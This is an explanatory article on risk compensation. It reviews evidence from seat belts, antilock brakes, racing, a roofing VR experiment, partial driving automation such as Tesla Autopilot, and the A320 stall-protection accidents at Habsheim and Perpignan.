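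They add that belt use rose from roughly 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. With a belt that works 45% of the time, that rise should have cut occupants' deaths by about 14% if nothing else had changed. But smartphones spread through American cars in the same years, and they concede that the comparison does not control for other influences. The evidence on belts therefore suggests at most a small increase in risk-taking. The state laws are fairly good evidence of cause because drivers did not choose when their state would act.

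### Antilock brakes

An antilock braking system (ABS) eases the brakes when a wheel is about to lock, so the driver can still steer while braking as hard as possible. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) summarise track tests by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. ABS shortened stopping distances on most surfaces but lengthened them by about 27% on loose gravel. It almost always made the cars more stable. ABS does not help a driver who takes a bend too fast to hold the road.

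The Munich taxi study tested risk homeostasis directly. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers hypothesized that antilock brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. They chose antilock brakes because the system had done well in tests but few cars had it yet. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without it, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they measured the cabs' acceleration and studied how the drivers behaved and what they thought.

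The two groups crashed at about the same rate over the three years. If anything, the antilock cabs crashed slightly more often. The groups also had different types of crash. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were under certain conditions. Both resemble the lapses of attention and the misreadings described in the first section, and neither requires a deliberate choice to accept more danger.

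Random assignment makes this the strongest design in the debate, but the study cannot show that the offset was complete. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. A good chance of detecting a 10% drop requires about 1,500 crashes in each group, probably more than one city's taxi drivers would have in three years. The Munich result is therefore consistent with either a full or a partial offset. The evidence that drivers changed their behavior is stronger than the estimate of how much that change reduced the safety benefit.

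Sagberg and colleagues studied taxi drivers in Norway to learn which kinds of safety measure drivers adapt to (*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, 1997). Drivers whose cabs had ABS followed the vehicle in front more closely, as one would expect from people who trust their brakes, and this uses up the margin that the brakes provide. But the cabs' owners had chosen their own equipment, so the drivers may have differed in other ways.

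Mazzae and colleagues report Kahane's finding from American crash records that cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Later studies by Hertz and colleagues found that much of the harm had shrunk or disappeared in newer data. The first studies of General Motors cars from 1992 found fewer fatal crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but a higher risk of death for people inside the antilock cars. This is the reverse of the shift that Peltzman described, and it is hard to explain by drivers speeding to compensate, since that should endanger everyone nearby.

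One explanation is that drivers used the brakes wrongly. In *The antilock braking system anomaly*, Harless and Hoffer compared misuse with risk compensation and found strong evidence for misuse, which they connected with drinking drivers. NHTSA had suspected a related error, in which a driver brakes hard, swerves, and leaves the road because the wheels still steer. Its track and simulator tests showed that drivers sometimes steer too much in an emergency, but too rarely to explain the crashes.

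NHTSA also checked whether people drive faster with ABS. Mazzae and colleagues measured the speeds of passing cars on Ohio highways with a laser gun and used filmed license plates to look up which cars had the system. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the extra single-vehicle crashes "cannot be attributed to behavioral adaptation". That goes further than their data allow. They recorded only speed, in daylight and at a few highway sites, and could not have detected the shorter following distances that the Norwegian researchers found. In a later study, NHTSA again found no effect on how people drove, especially in normal conditions.

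Two studies of ordinary drivers reached different conclusions. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory asked drivers how many accidents they had had, and adjusted the answers for age, sex, experience and mileage. It concluded that ABS could reduce the number of accidents but had not yet fully done so. In Washington State, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) concluded that riskier driving seemed to have offset the benefits of both early airbags and ABS. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* overstated this, claiming that neither device reduces accidents or injuries. The American crash data do not support that claim for ABS, which did prevent some kinds of crash.

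### Why antilock brakes and belts differ

Antilock brakes differ from belts on only one of Hedlund's four conditions, effect, because a belt doesn't change how the car stops or turns. But drivers have to feel the difference ABS makes, and many do not. In a national telephone survey for NHTSA, many people did not know what ABS did or whether their own car had it, and some misread the sensation in the brake pedal when the system activated. This may explain why the Munich taxi drivers compensated and the Ohio motorists apparently did not. A city taxi driver brakes hard often enough to learn what the car can do, whereas someone on an interstate may never have felt the system operate. Consistent with this, in a closed-course experiment, people who had heard about the benefits of ABS and practised with it drove faster and braked later than people in cars with ordinary brakes who had received no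 explanation.

The size of the benefit also matters, and Hedlund's list leaves it out. The break-even formula from the first section gives the rise in danger that would cancel the gain from each device:

| Equipment | Reduction in danger if behavior stays the same | Rise in danger that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes (the German forecast for severe crashes) | 10% to 15% | 11% to 18% |
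| Seat belt (risk of death in a crash) | 45% | 82% |

A driver could plausibly undo the benefit of ABS by following a little more closely, but to undo the benefit of a seat belt he would have to nearly double his rate of serious crashes. ABS addresses a larger share of the danger on a motorcycle than in a car, because a rider whose wheel locks can easily fall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2010 that motorcycles with ABS were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without it. Riders who pay extra for safer brakes may also be more careful, so the brakes probably account for only part of the difference. In the many fields that researchers have studied since Peltzman, people have usually offset less than half of the direct safety benefit by taking more risk.

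### Motor racing

Racing drivers come closer to a full offset. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and both found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Races are useful to study because the same drivers compete on the same tracks and officials record the crashes, so researchers don't have to infer behavior from national death rates. These two papers and the Formula One study in the previous section, which found that casualties did not fall, are the best evidence that people can offset a large part of a safety gain by taking more risks.

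Racing drivers are weak evidence about commuters. A racing driver wins money and position by going slightly faster, knows exactly what his car can survive, and has a team that wants him to push it, so all four of Hedlund's conditions hold strongly. The sport also attracts people who accept danger more readily than most. An ordinary driver who would save half a minute on the way to work has much less reason to respond to a safer car by driving faster.

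### The roofing experiment

In construction, the most widely repeated figure comes from a virtual reality experiment. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023), in *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces*, describe people laying asphalt shingles on a real roof section with a 27-degree slope. A projected scene, with simulated wind and street noise, made them feel 20 feet above the ground. The participants were 33 students with at least a year of construction experience, according to Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*.

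They worked under three levels of protection:

- a hard hat, gloves and knee pads, with nothing to stop a fall
- the same gear plus a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who falls
- both of these plus a guardrail along the roof's edge, which is meant to prevent the fall

*Presence, Mixed Reality, and Risk-Taking Behavior* (Hasanzadeh, Polys and de la Garza, 2020) reports that every participant worked under all three conditions, although Purdue's article describes separate groups. The researchers varied the order, so the differences do not simply reflect practice. Sensors on the head and ankles tracked where people stood and how far they leaned, and wearable devices recorded signs of stress.

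With more protection, people stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. These measures of risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. The World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* later reported that fully equipped "workers" took 55% more risk, omitting the "as much as" and the fact that the workers were students. Mohammadhasanzadeh (2020), in *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies*, the dissertation from which the project grew, adds that participants had more near-misses when they had protection. They also responded more strongly to the guardrail than to the fall-arrest system alone. That fits Elvik's expectation, from the previous section, that people adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to those that make them less severe.

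The students probably took more risks to work faster. *Productivity-Safety Model*, a companion paper, reports that lower perceived risk and a wish to get more done led participants to take more risks. However, the students knew they couldn't fall off the roof. The simulation was realistic enough that their behavior differed between conditions, but it can't show how much risk a roofer would take with a real drop below him.

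Standing nearer the edge also does not make a protected worker less safe than an unprotected one. If risky behavior rises by 55% and falls rise in proportion, protection that stops 90% of falls still leaves only about 16% of the original number (1.55 × 0.1 = 0.155). The extra exposure would cancel the benefit only if the equipment stopped about 35% of falls or fewer. The greater danger comes from failures the equipment doesn't protect against, such as a harness clipped to a weak anchor. Mohammadhasanzadeh writes that the results do not necessarily mean safety equipment is useless, and that the danger comes from misjudging how well it works. The experiment is good evidence that visible protection changed what these participants did. Injury records from building sites would be needed to establish whether real roofers respond as strongly and whether more of them get hurt as a result.

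## Driver-assistance systems used beyond their limits

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving for as long as the driver leaves them on, whereas antilock brakes help for only a second or two in an emergency. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the car at a speed the driver picks and slows it to keep a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call the combination partial driving automation, or Level 2. Volvo sells it as Pilot Assist, Nissan as ProPILOT Assist, General Motors as Super Cruise and Tesla as Autopilot.

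Driver-assistance systems are usually designed for limited-access highways, which have no crossroads or driveways. Even there, the driver has to keep watching the road, because the system can miss an obstacle or stop working without much notice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* quotes Tesla's Model 3 manual, which restricts automatic steering to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". The system therefore handles routine steering and spacing, while the driver has to catch whatever it misses. The NTSB adds that people are poor at supervising automation.

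Nobody has proved these systems safe, and in the US no authority approves them before sale. Carmakers certify that their own models meet the federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates afterwards if something looks wrong. In Europe, an authority has to approve the model first. In September 2026, one day after Tesla's driverless Cybercab entered commercial service, NHTSA began to examine how Tesla had certified it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026). Drivers' confidence therefore comes from the product's name, the advertising and many uneventful miles rather than from a formal guarantee.

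### Speeding with cruise control on

Most of the field evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) studied 40 Boston-area drivers who drove a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, they were over the speed limit 77% of the time when driving manually, 95% when using adaptive cruise control and 96% when they also used lane centering.

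Drivers exceeded the speed limit by more with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on than with it off. The difference was largest where the limit was 55 mph, at a little over 1 mph. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) uses a standard formula, not data on real crashes, to estimate that the extra speeding raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. If that is right, ACC would have to prevent about 9% of fatal crashes in other ways to offset the added risk. It may well do so, since it generally keeps a longer gap than human drivers do and starts braking sooner.

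Some of the jump from 77% to 95% probably comes from how cruise control holds speed. A driver using the pedal who wants to go slightly over the limit will sometimes drift below it, whereas cruise control keeps him over it all the time. That would not explain why speeders went over by more, but the buttons might, because both cars let drivers raise the set speed in steps of 5 mph. Drivers also choose when to switch ACC on, and they may do it when the road makes speeding easy.

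With those reservations, this is the closest example of risk compensation in the strict sense in the driver-assistance research. The driver sets the speed himself, can see the speed limit and arrives sooner by exceeding it. Explaining to him what ACC does and doesn't cover probably wouldn't change how fast he drives. The study cannot show that he speeds because he feels safer, since ACC also makes speeding take less effort.

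### Attention

Inattention is a different response, and the evidence for it is mixed. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers and filmed them. At first the drivers were about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Adaptive cruise control alone had no such effect, so the disengagement seems to begin when the car also steers.

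Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, then extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A was essentially the original ten. Analysts used the video to record when drivers handled a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves and so on. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on these activities.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
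|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first half of the month and the second. This fits the idea that people become complacent once a system has worked well for a while. But the figures in the last column are uncertain. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by an unknown number of its ten drivers, so a couple of long distractions could account for it. In group A, the increase was not statistically significant for all tasks taken together, but it was for eating, grooming and similar tasks, and for driving with both hands off the wheel (from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%).

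Group C supplied far more data, and its drivers did not become more distracted with experience. They were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, roughly twice their rate in manual driving. Volvo had updated the software for this group, and the researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways. The training also emphasized different things. Groups A and B heard mainly about the operating domain and the system's limits, while group C heard mainly about the system's benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The training may explain why group C's results differed, but the study design can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

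The trial can't show whether Pilot Assist made drivers more distracted, because the researchers did not assign when drivers used it. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch the system on first, but would have eaten while driving anyway. Group B's manual driving did become less distracted as its assisted driving became more distracted, which fits this explanation, though with these numbers the pattern may be chance.

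Owners' reports of their own behavior are consistent with the video. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems, and all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, which may account for much of the gap. Users who treat their cars as self-driving partly misunderstand what the system can do, so a clearer explanation could help them, though it would not help the speeder.

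### The Autopilot crashes

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S hit a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads like this one, which had junctions with local streets. Brown had set the speed at 74 mph, and his hands were on the wheel for about 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's over-reliance on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for allowing him to disengage from driving for so long. NHTSA closed its own investigation, which covered 43,781 cars, without a recall.

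Almost the same thing happened at Delray Beach on March 1, 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway in front of a Model 3, whose driver neither braked nor steered, and the trailer sheared off the car's roof. NTSB investigators counted 34 side roads and driveways along five miles of that highway. The driver, who died, took this road to work every day. He had a clean driving record and had researched Teslas for years before buying one, and his wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot. He had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and for the last 7.7 seconds the car sensed no pressure from his hands on the wheel.

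The driver in this crash was both speeding and inattentive, and the two effects can be separated. The speed limit was 55 mph, and he had set the cruise control to 69. The truck began to cross no more than about four seconds before the impact, when the car was at most about 400 feet away. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking on a dry road, a driver needs about 380 feet to stop from 69 mph and about 265 from 55. An attentive driver might just have stopped from 69 mph, and would probably have stopped comfortably from 55. His speed therefore left almost no margin for a delayed reaction, and his inattention took up what remained.

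The NTSB again named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's over-reliance as the probable cause. It added three contributing causes: Autopilot's design let the driver disengage from driving, Tesla had not limited the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA had no method of checking whether carmakers had built in adequate safeguards. According to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*, this was the third fatal crash in which the NTSB had found over-reliance on Autopilot, and NHTSA had been reluctant to regulate.

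Individual crashes are weak evidence that the automation caused the inattention. The Delray Beach driver was on his daily commute before dawn, when a driver can miss a truck in any car, and phone records showed that he was not calling or texting. The sensor measured only turning force on the wheel, so its data can't establish whether a driver was paying attention. Still, a driver who steers for himself can hardly leave the wheel alone for 36 minutes, as Brown did. It is much more certain that drivers used the systems outside their operating domain, because the roads they were on are documented.

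NHTSA reached a similar conclusion when it closed a longer investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It found that drivers expected more of the system than it could deliver, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In December 2023, during that investigation, Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had on American roads, to do more to keep drivers attentive (*ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* gives the figure). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for another fatal Autopilot crash, from 2019, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The jury assigned the larger share of the blame to the driver, who had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

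The investigations open in 2026 mostly concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also responds to traffic lights and changes lanes. Despite its name, it too needs an attentive driver.

- In October 2025 NHTSA began a review of 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).
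- In March 2026 it moved an inquiry into FSD in poor visibility to the last stage before a decision on a recall. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reports that this covers 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal.
- In June 2026 it opened a probe after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), which does not establish that he was.

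When a car using driver assistance runs a red light, the covered part has failed, and counting this as evidence of risk compensation would be a mistake. The driver's response matters only in explaining why nobody braked.

### Crash rates

Cars with partial automation don't seem to crash more, as might be expected if drivers speed more and watch less, but they don't clearly crash less either. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues and BMWs with and without partial automation in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. The comparison cars already had crash-avoidance features, which step in only when a collision or lane departure is imminent. One of these, automatic emergency braking, roughly halved the Rogue's rear-end crashes on highways on its own.

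Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on highways than those with emergency braking alone, but something other than the automation was evidently making these cars safer. On roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system, they had 43% fewer. Lane-departure crashes followed the same pattern, down 25% on highways and 31% on slow roads, and the gap on highways was widest in the dark. IIHS (2024) suggests headlights as an explanation, because buyers who got ProPILOT Assist were more likely to get better ones. These buyers may also have been more careful.

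For BMWs the estimate was 11% fewer lane-departure crashes, with a margin of error from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, and that people should regard partial automation as a convenience. The data give no evidence of net harm either, but they could easily miss a benefit or a harm, because she knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on. In one trial, drivers used Pilot Assist for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles, so even a large effect on attention would be heavily diluted in the crash data. The cars were also early models. The behavior studies show changes that ought to raise risk, but nobody has yet shown how much of the system's potential benefit those changes cancel.

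### Which remedies change behavior

Driver monitoring changes behavior quickly, though not always as its designers want. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which IIHS and MIT researchers followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor that detects turning force on the wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, Autopilot showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

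Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings and responded to all but 72 before the alarms escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned the timing. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel, and they let go again sooner after a reminder ended. About half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The drivers nudged the wheel because the system rewarded it, as the multitask model in the second section predicts when an employer can measure only one of two tasks.

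Better reminders may not be enough. Volvo made its hands-off warnings more urgent in July 2018, but the drivers who had the new version (group C) were the most distracted of the three groups. Cameras that track the eyes come closer to measuring attention, but owners have found ways around those too. Soha reports that a congressman's letter to the US transport secretary in September 2026 described Tesla drivers covering the cabin camera with a folded banknote or wearing sunglasses. The letter followed an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. These videos show that monitoring can fail, but not how often, because people don't film the drivers it keeps awake.

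Limiting where a system can operate, by contrast, doesn't depend on persuading anyone. General Motors restricts Super Cruise to highways that it has mapped. A similar restriction on Autopilot would have prevented its use at Delray Beach and probably at Williston, whatever the drivers believed. They might still have been speeding and failed to notice the truck, but they would have had to steer. Of the available remedies, this one seems most likely to stop drivers from using a system outside its operating domain.

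Restricting a system to the conditions it handles well does not address drivers' attention within those conditions. Super Cruise users were the most likely of the three groups to say they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, and the restriction could even encourage this. It also has not produced a visible drop in crashes. Cicchino cites a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk, and data showing that 28% of the cars with the system had never used it.

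A third approach is to keep the driver physically involved. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. Owners of cars with these systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when the driving got tense, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This is encouraging, but it rests on what people said they would do, and the owners chose their own cars, so the systems may not explain the whole difference.

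None of these measures addresses speeding, since an attentive driver on a mapped highway can still set the cruise control to 80. The direct remedy is to cap the speed drivers can set or tie it to the posted limit. IIHS raises that possibility but notes that the riskiest drivers might then stop using ACC and lose its main safety benefit, longer following distances.

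## Flight envelope protection and the A320 accidents at Habsheim and Perpignan

Airlines prescribe how their pilots fly, so Hedlund's checklist predicts that pilots will seldom take more risk because of a protection, except where the rules are loose. Two accidents to the Airbus A320, an airliner whose computers protect it against stalling, fit that prediction. Both happened outside ordinary airline flying, at Habsheim in 1988 and near Perpignan in 2008. In each, experienced pilots deliberately slowed the aircraft towards a stall and trusted the computers to prevent one.

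### How the A320 prevents a stall

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, defines it in training material on stalls as the angle between the wing and its direction of motion. When an aircraft slows down, the pilot has to raise the nose to increase this angle and keep the same lift. Beyond a certain angle, the wing stalls: the air stops flowing smoothly over it, the lift drops and the aircraft begins to fall. The aircraft loses height during recovery because the pilot has to lower the nose and regain speed.

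Older airliners warn the pilot that a stall is near. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) notes that a number of crews have stalled despite such warnings. The A320 was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which the sidestick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Software can therefore limit the effect of the pilot's commands, a feature called flight envelope protection.

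France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published the findings of the commission that investigated the Habsheim crash. BEA's *Final Report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* gives the protections on that aircraft as follows:

| Angle of attack | What the system does | Can the crew turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5° | The stick starts to command an angle of attack instead of a change in flight path | No |
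| 15° | The engines go to full thrust automatically, but only above 100 feet | Yes |
| 17.5° | The angle increases no further, even with the stick fully back | No |

The limit of 17.5° keeps a margin below the stall. The angles differ between models and flap settings, but the arrangement is the same.

This limit guarantees that the wing keeps producing lift, but not that the aircraft can climb. Lift grows with the square of speed. If *V*min is the lowest speed at which the wing can carry the aircraft's weight at the maximum permitted angle, then at a speed *V* the wing can produce up to (*V*/*V*min)² times the weight. At 20% above *V*min, that is 1.44 times the weight, and the pilot can use the extra 44% to curve the flight path upwards. At *V*min there is no extra lift. Drag is also very high at such low speeds, so overcoming it takes most of the engines' thrust and leaves little for climbing.

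### Habsheim, 1988

On June 26, 1988, an Air France A320 with 130 passengers and six crew flew past an air show at Habsheim, near Mulhouse. Air France had received the plane two days earlier. The captain, Michel Asseline, ran the airline's A320 training and had flown more than 10,000 hours, 138 of them in an A320.

The cockpit recorder captured the captain's briefing. He would fly along the runway at 100 feet with the wheels down and let the aircraft slow to its maximum angle of attack. The first officer would use engine thrust to hold it level, then apply full power on the captain's signal. The captain planned to disable the automatic thrust protection, because it would have cut in at 15° and ended the demonstration of the angle-of-attack protection. He told the first officer that he had done the maneuver twenty times.

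The crew had never seen the aerodrome and recognised it late. They started their descent only 5.5 nautical miles away, too close to lose height and speed gradually, so the captain kept the engines at idle all the way down. The aircraft passed 100 feet still sinking at about 600 feet per minute and levelled off near 30 feet. It flew the length of the 640-metre grass strip in about ten seconds. A forest with trees averaging 12 metres (about 40 feet) tall began 60 metres beyond the end of the strip.

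The captain pushed the levers to full power about five seconds before the aircraft reached the trees. Jet engines need time to speed up from idle, and these took four seconds to go from 29% to 67% of their maximum fan speed and another second to reach 83%. The certification rules require enough thrust for a specified climb eight seconds after the pilot asks for it, and the commission found that the engines were on course to meet that standard.

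At Habsheim, the A320's tail touched the treetops first. The aircraft sank into the forest and caught fire, and three passengers died in the fire. The aircraft had not stalled. Its stall protection had been active for about the last four seconds, and its angle of attack had reached about 15°, below the 17.5° limit.

#### Why the commission blamed confidence in the protections

The commission listed "some overconfidence", which the A320's new features may have inspired in the captain, as a contributing factor. It gave several reasons.

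A320 training emphasised the protections, which made pilots feel safer, and the commission considered that feeling justified. But instructors demonstrated the protections by flying at the limit, and pilots could come to see the edge of the flight envelope as a normal place to fly. Pilots of earlier aircraft learn to keep a margin above the minimum speed, and the commission thought they would probably not have considered such a maneuver so close to a stall.

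The commission also thought that training had perhaps not stressed enough that a limit still restricts performance even when pilots cannot exceed it. The A320 was flying at 151 knots as it passed 100 feet and at about 112 knots near the trees. Ignoring drag, it could have converted that difference in speed into about 450 feet of climb without engine thrust. By letting the speed fall, the crew gave up their quickest way to climb over the trees.

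The training flights did not reveal this drawback. Instructors demonstrated slow flight from a steady, level condition, with the engines already at high power to overcome the drag. When the pilot adds power from there, the aircraft climbs almost at once, even with the stick fully back. The commission called this demonstration highly impressive. At Habsheim, however, the engines were idling. The commission accepted that the captain had probably done his maneuver about twenty times, but not at that height.

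The commission recommended that A320 training teach pilots that performance limits still apply, as on any other aircraft, and that airlines carry no passengers on air show flights. In the first section's terms, it treated the accident partly as a misreading of what the guarantee covered. That seems right, though the captain knew the system far better than most of his colleagues, because what he knew was mainly a maneuver that had always worked.

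#### The captain's account and the other causes

Both pilots said immediately after the crash that the engines had not delivered the power they asked for. Their claim had some basis, because other A320 crews had sometimes reported slow engine acceleration at low altitude. The commission said that this fault did not occur on the Habsheim flight and that the conditions for it were absent. The pilots declined to comment on the commission's draft, reserving their remarks for the judicial inquiry.

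The commission's evidence on the engines is strong. It measured their speed from the flight data recorder, the noise on the cockpit recorder and the soundtrack of a spectator's video, and all three agreed. The first reading of the flight data contained an eight-second error, which the commission attributed to a fold in the tape or dust. The error ended about two seconds before the captain moved the thrust levers, so it did not affect the record of the engines' response, and later readings recovered the data. Commission members who re-flew the maneuver also felt that the engines were slow to respond, so the captain's impression was probably sincere, even though the engines worked normally.

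The protections explain the crew's plan better than how they flew it. The decision to slow to the maximum angle of attack clearly depended on the guarantee, because without a limit on that angle there would have been nothing to demonstrate. Flying at 30 feet with idling engines had other causes. The commission could not establish whether the captain went below 100 feet on purpose. He may have misjudged his height because the short strip and low control tower made everything look farther away, and because the raised nose put his eyes well above the tail. When the first officer warned him about pylons ahead, the captain told him not to worry.

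Air France's preparation was also poor. Its rules set a minimum of 100 feet for such passes, although French regulations required 170, and it had flown more than twenty of them since 1987 without much objection from the authorities. Nobody had briefed the crew on the site or sent them to see it. The accident is fairly good evidence that the protections led an expert to plan a riskier flight, but weaker evidence that they caused the crash, since the aircraft would probably have cleared the trees at the planned height.

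### Perpignan, 2008

In November 2008 the charter airline XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand. The lease required a flight to check the aircraft's systems, including the protections against stalling. The flight carried two XL Airways pilots, an Air New Zealand pilot in the observer's seat, three Air New Zealand engineers and an engineer from New Zealand's aviation authority, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. The captain had more than 7,000 hours on the type and was qualified to examine other A320 pilots. The full official account is BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), which Albright (2016), writing for other pilots, quotes at length.

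Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the airflow. Water got into two of the three. At about 32,000 feet it froze and jammed both vanes at almost the same angle, about 4°. The crew got no alert because the two readings agreed and were normal for cruise.

The computers therefore registered a small angle of attack however slowly the aircraft flew, and the protections could not trigger. The A320 also showed its pilots the wrong speeds for when the protections would act, because the computers calculate those speeds from the angle of attack. With the angle stuck, the displayed limits became a fixed fraction of the current speed. If the aircraft slowed by 10%, the limits also fell by 10%, so the display could never show the crew reaching them.

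#### The check

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety group, describes how Airbus test crews do this check. Before it begins, a test engineer reads out the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight, and the crew agree how to stop if a protection does not work. The pilot then steadies the aircraft at the lowest speed the autothrust allows, brings the engines to idle and slows by about one knot per second. Each protection should act in turn as the aircraft slows.

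The Perpignan crew did not do this. The captain asked for the speeds, and the Air New Zealand pilot answered only that they should slow until the automatic thrust engaged. The calculated minimum, which did not depend on the jammed sensors, was 107 knots. The aircraft slowed below that speed at 15:44:58. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, the stall warning sounded, because the third sensor was still working.

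The captain responded with full power and nose-down input, as pilots are trained to, but the automatic trim had already made recovery much harder by moving the horizontal tail fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed. The trim should have stopped when the first protection became active, but the jammed sensors had disabled this safeguard too. Soon after the warning, the flight computers changed to a more basic control mode with no automatic trim, and none of the pilots reacted to a message to trim by hand. At full power, the engines under the wings also push the nose up, and with the tail still set nose-up, the captain could not hold the nose down. The aircraft pitched to 57° nose-up, slowed to below 40 knots and fell into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

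#### How high the aircraft was

The published accounts give different altitudes for the check because they refer to different moments.

| Altitude | What it refers to | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Flight level 140 (about 14,000 feet) | Where Airbus' manual places the check | Albright |
| Flight level 100 (about 10,000 feet) | The lowest altitude at which the manual allows it | Flight Safety Foundation |
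| 4,080 feet | The captain reduced the engines to idle | Albright |
| 3,000 feet | He levelled off | Albright |
| 2,910 feet | The stall warning sounded | Albright |

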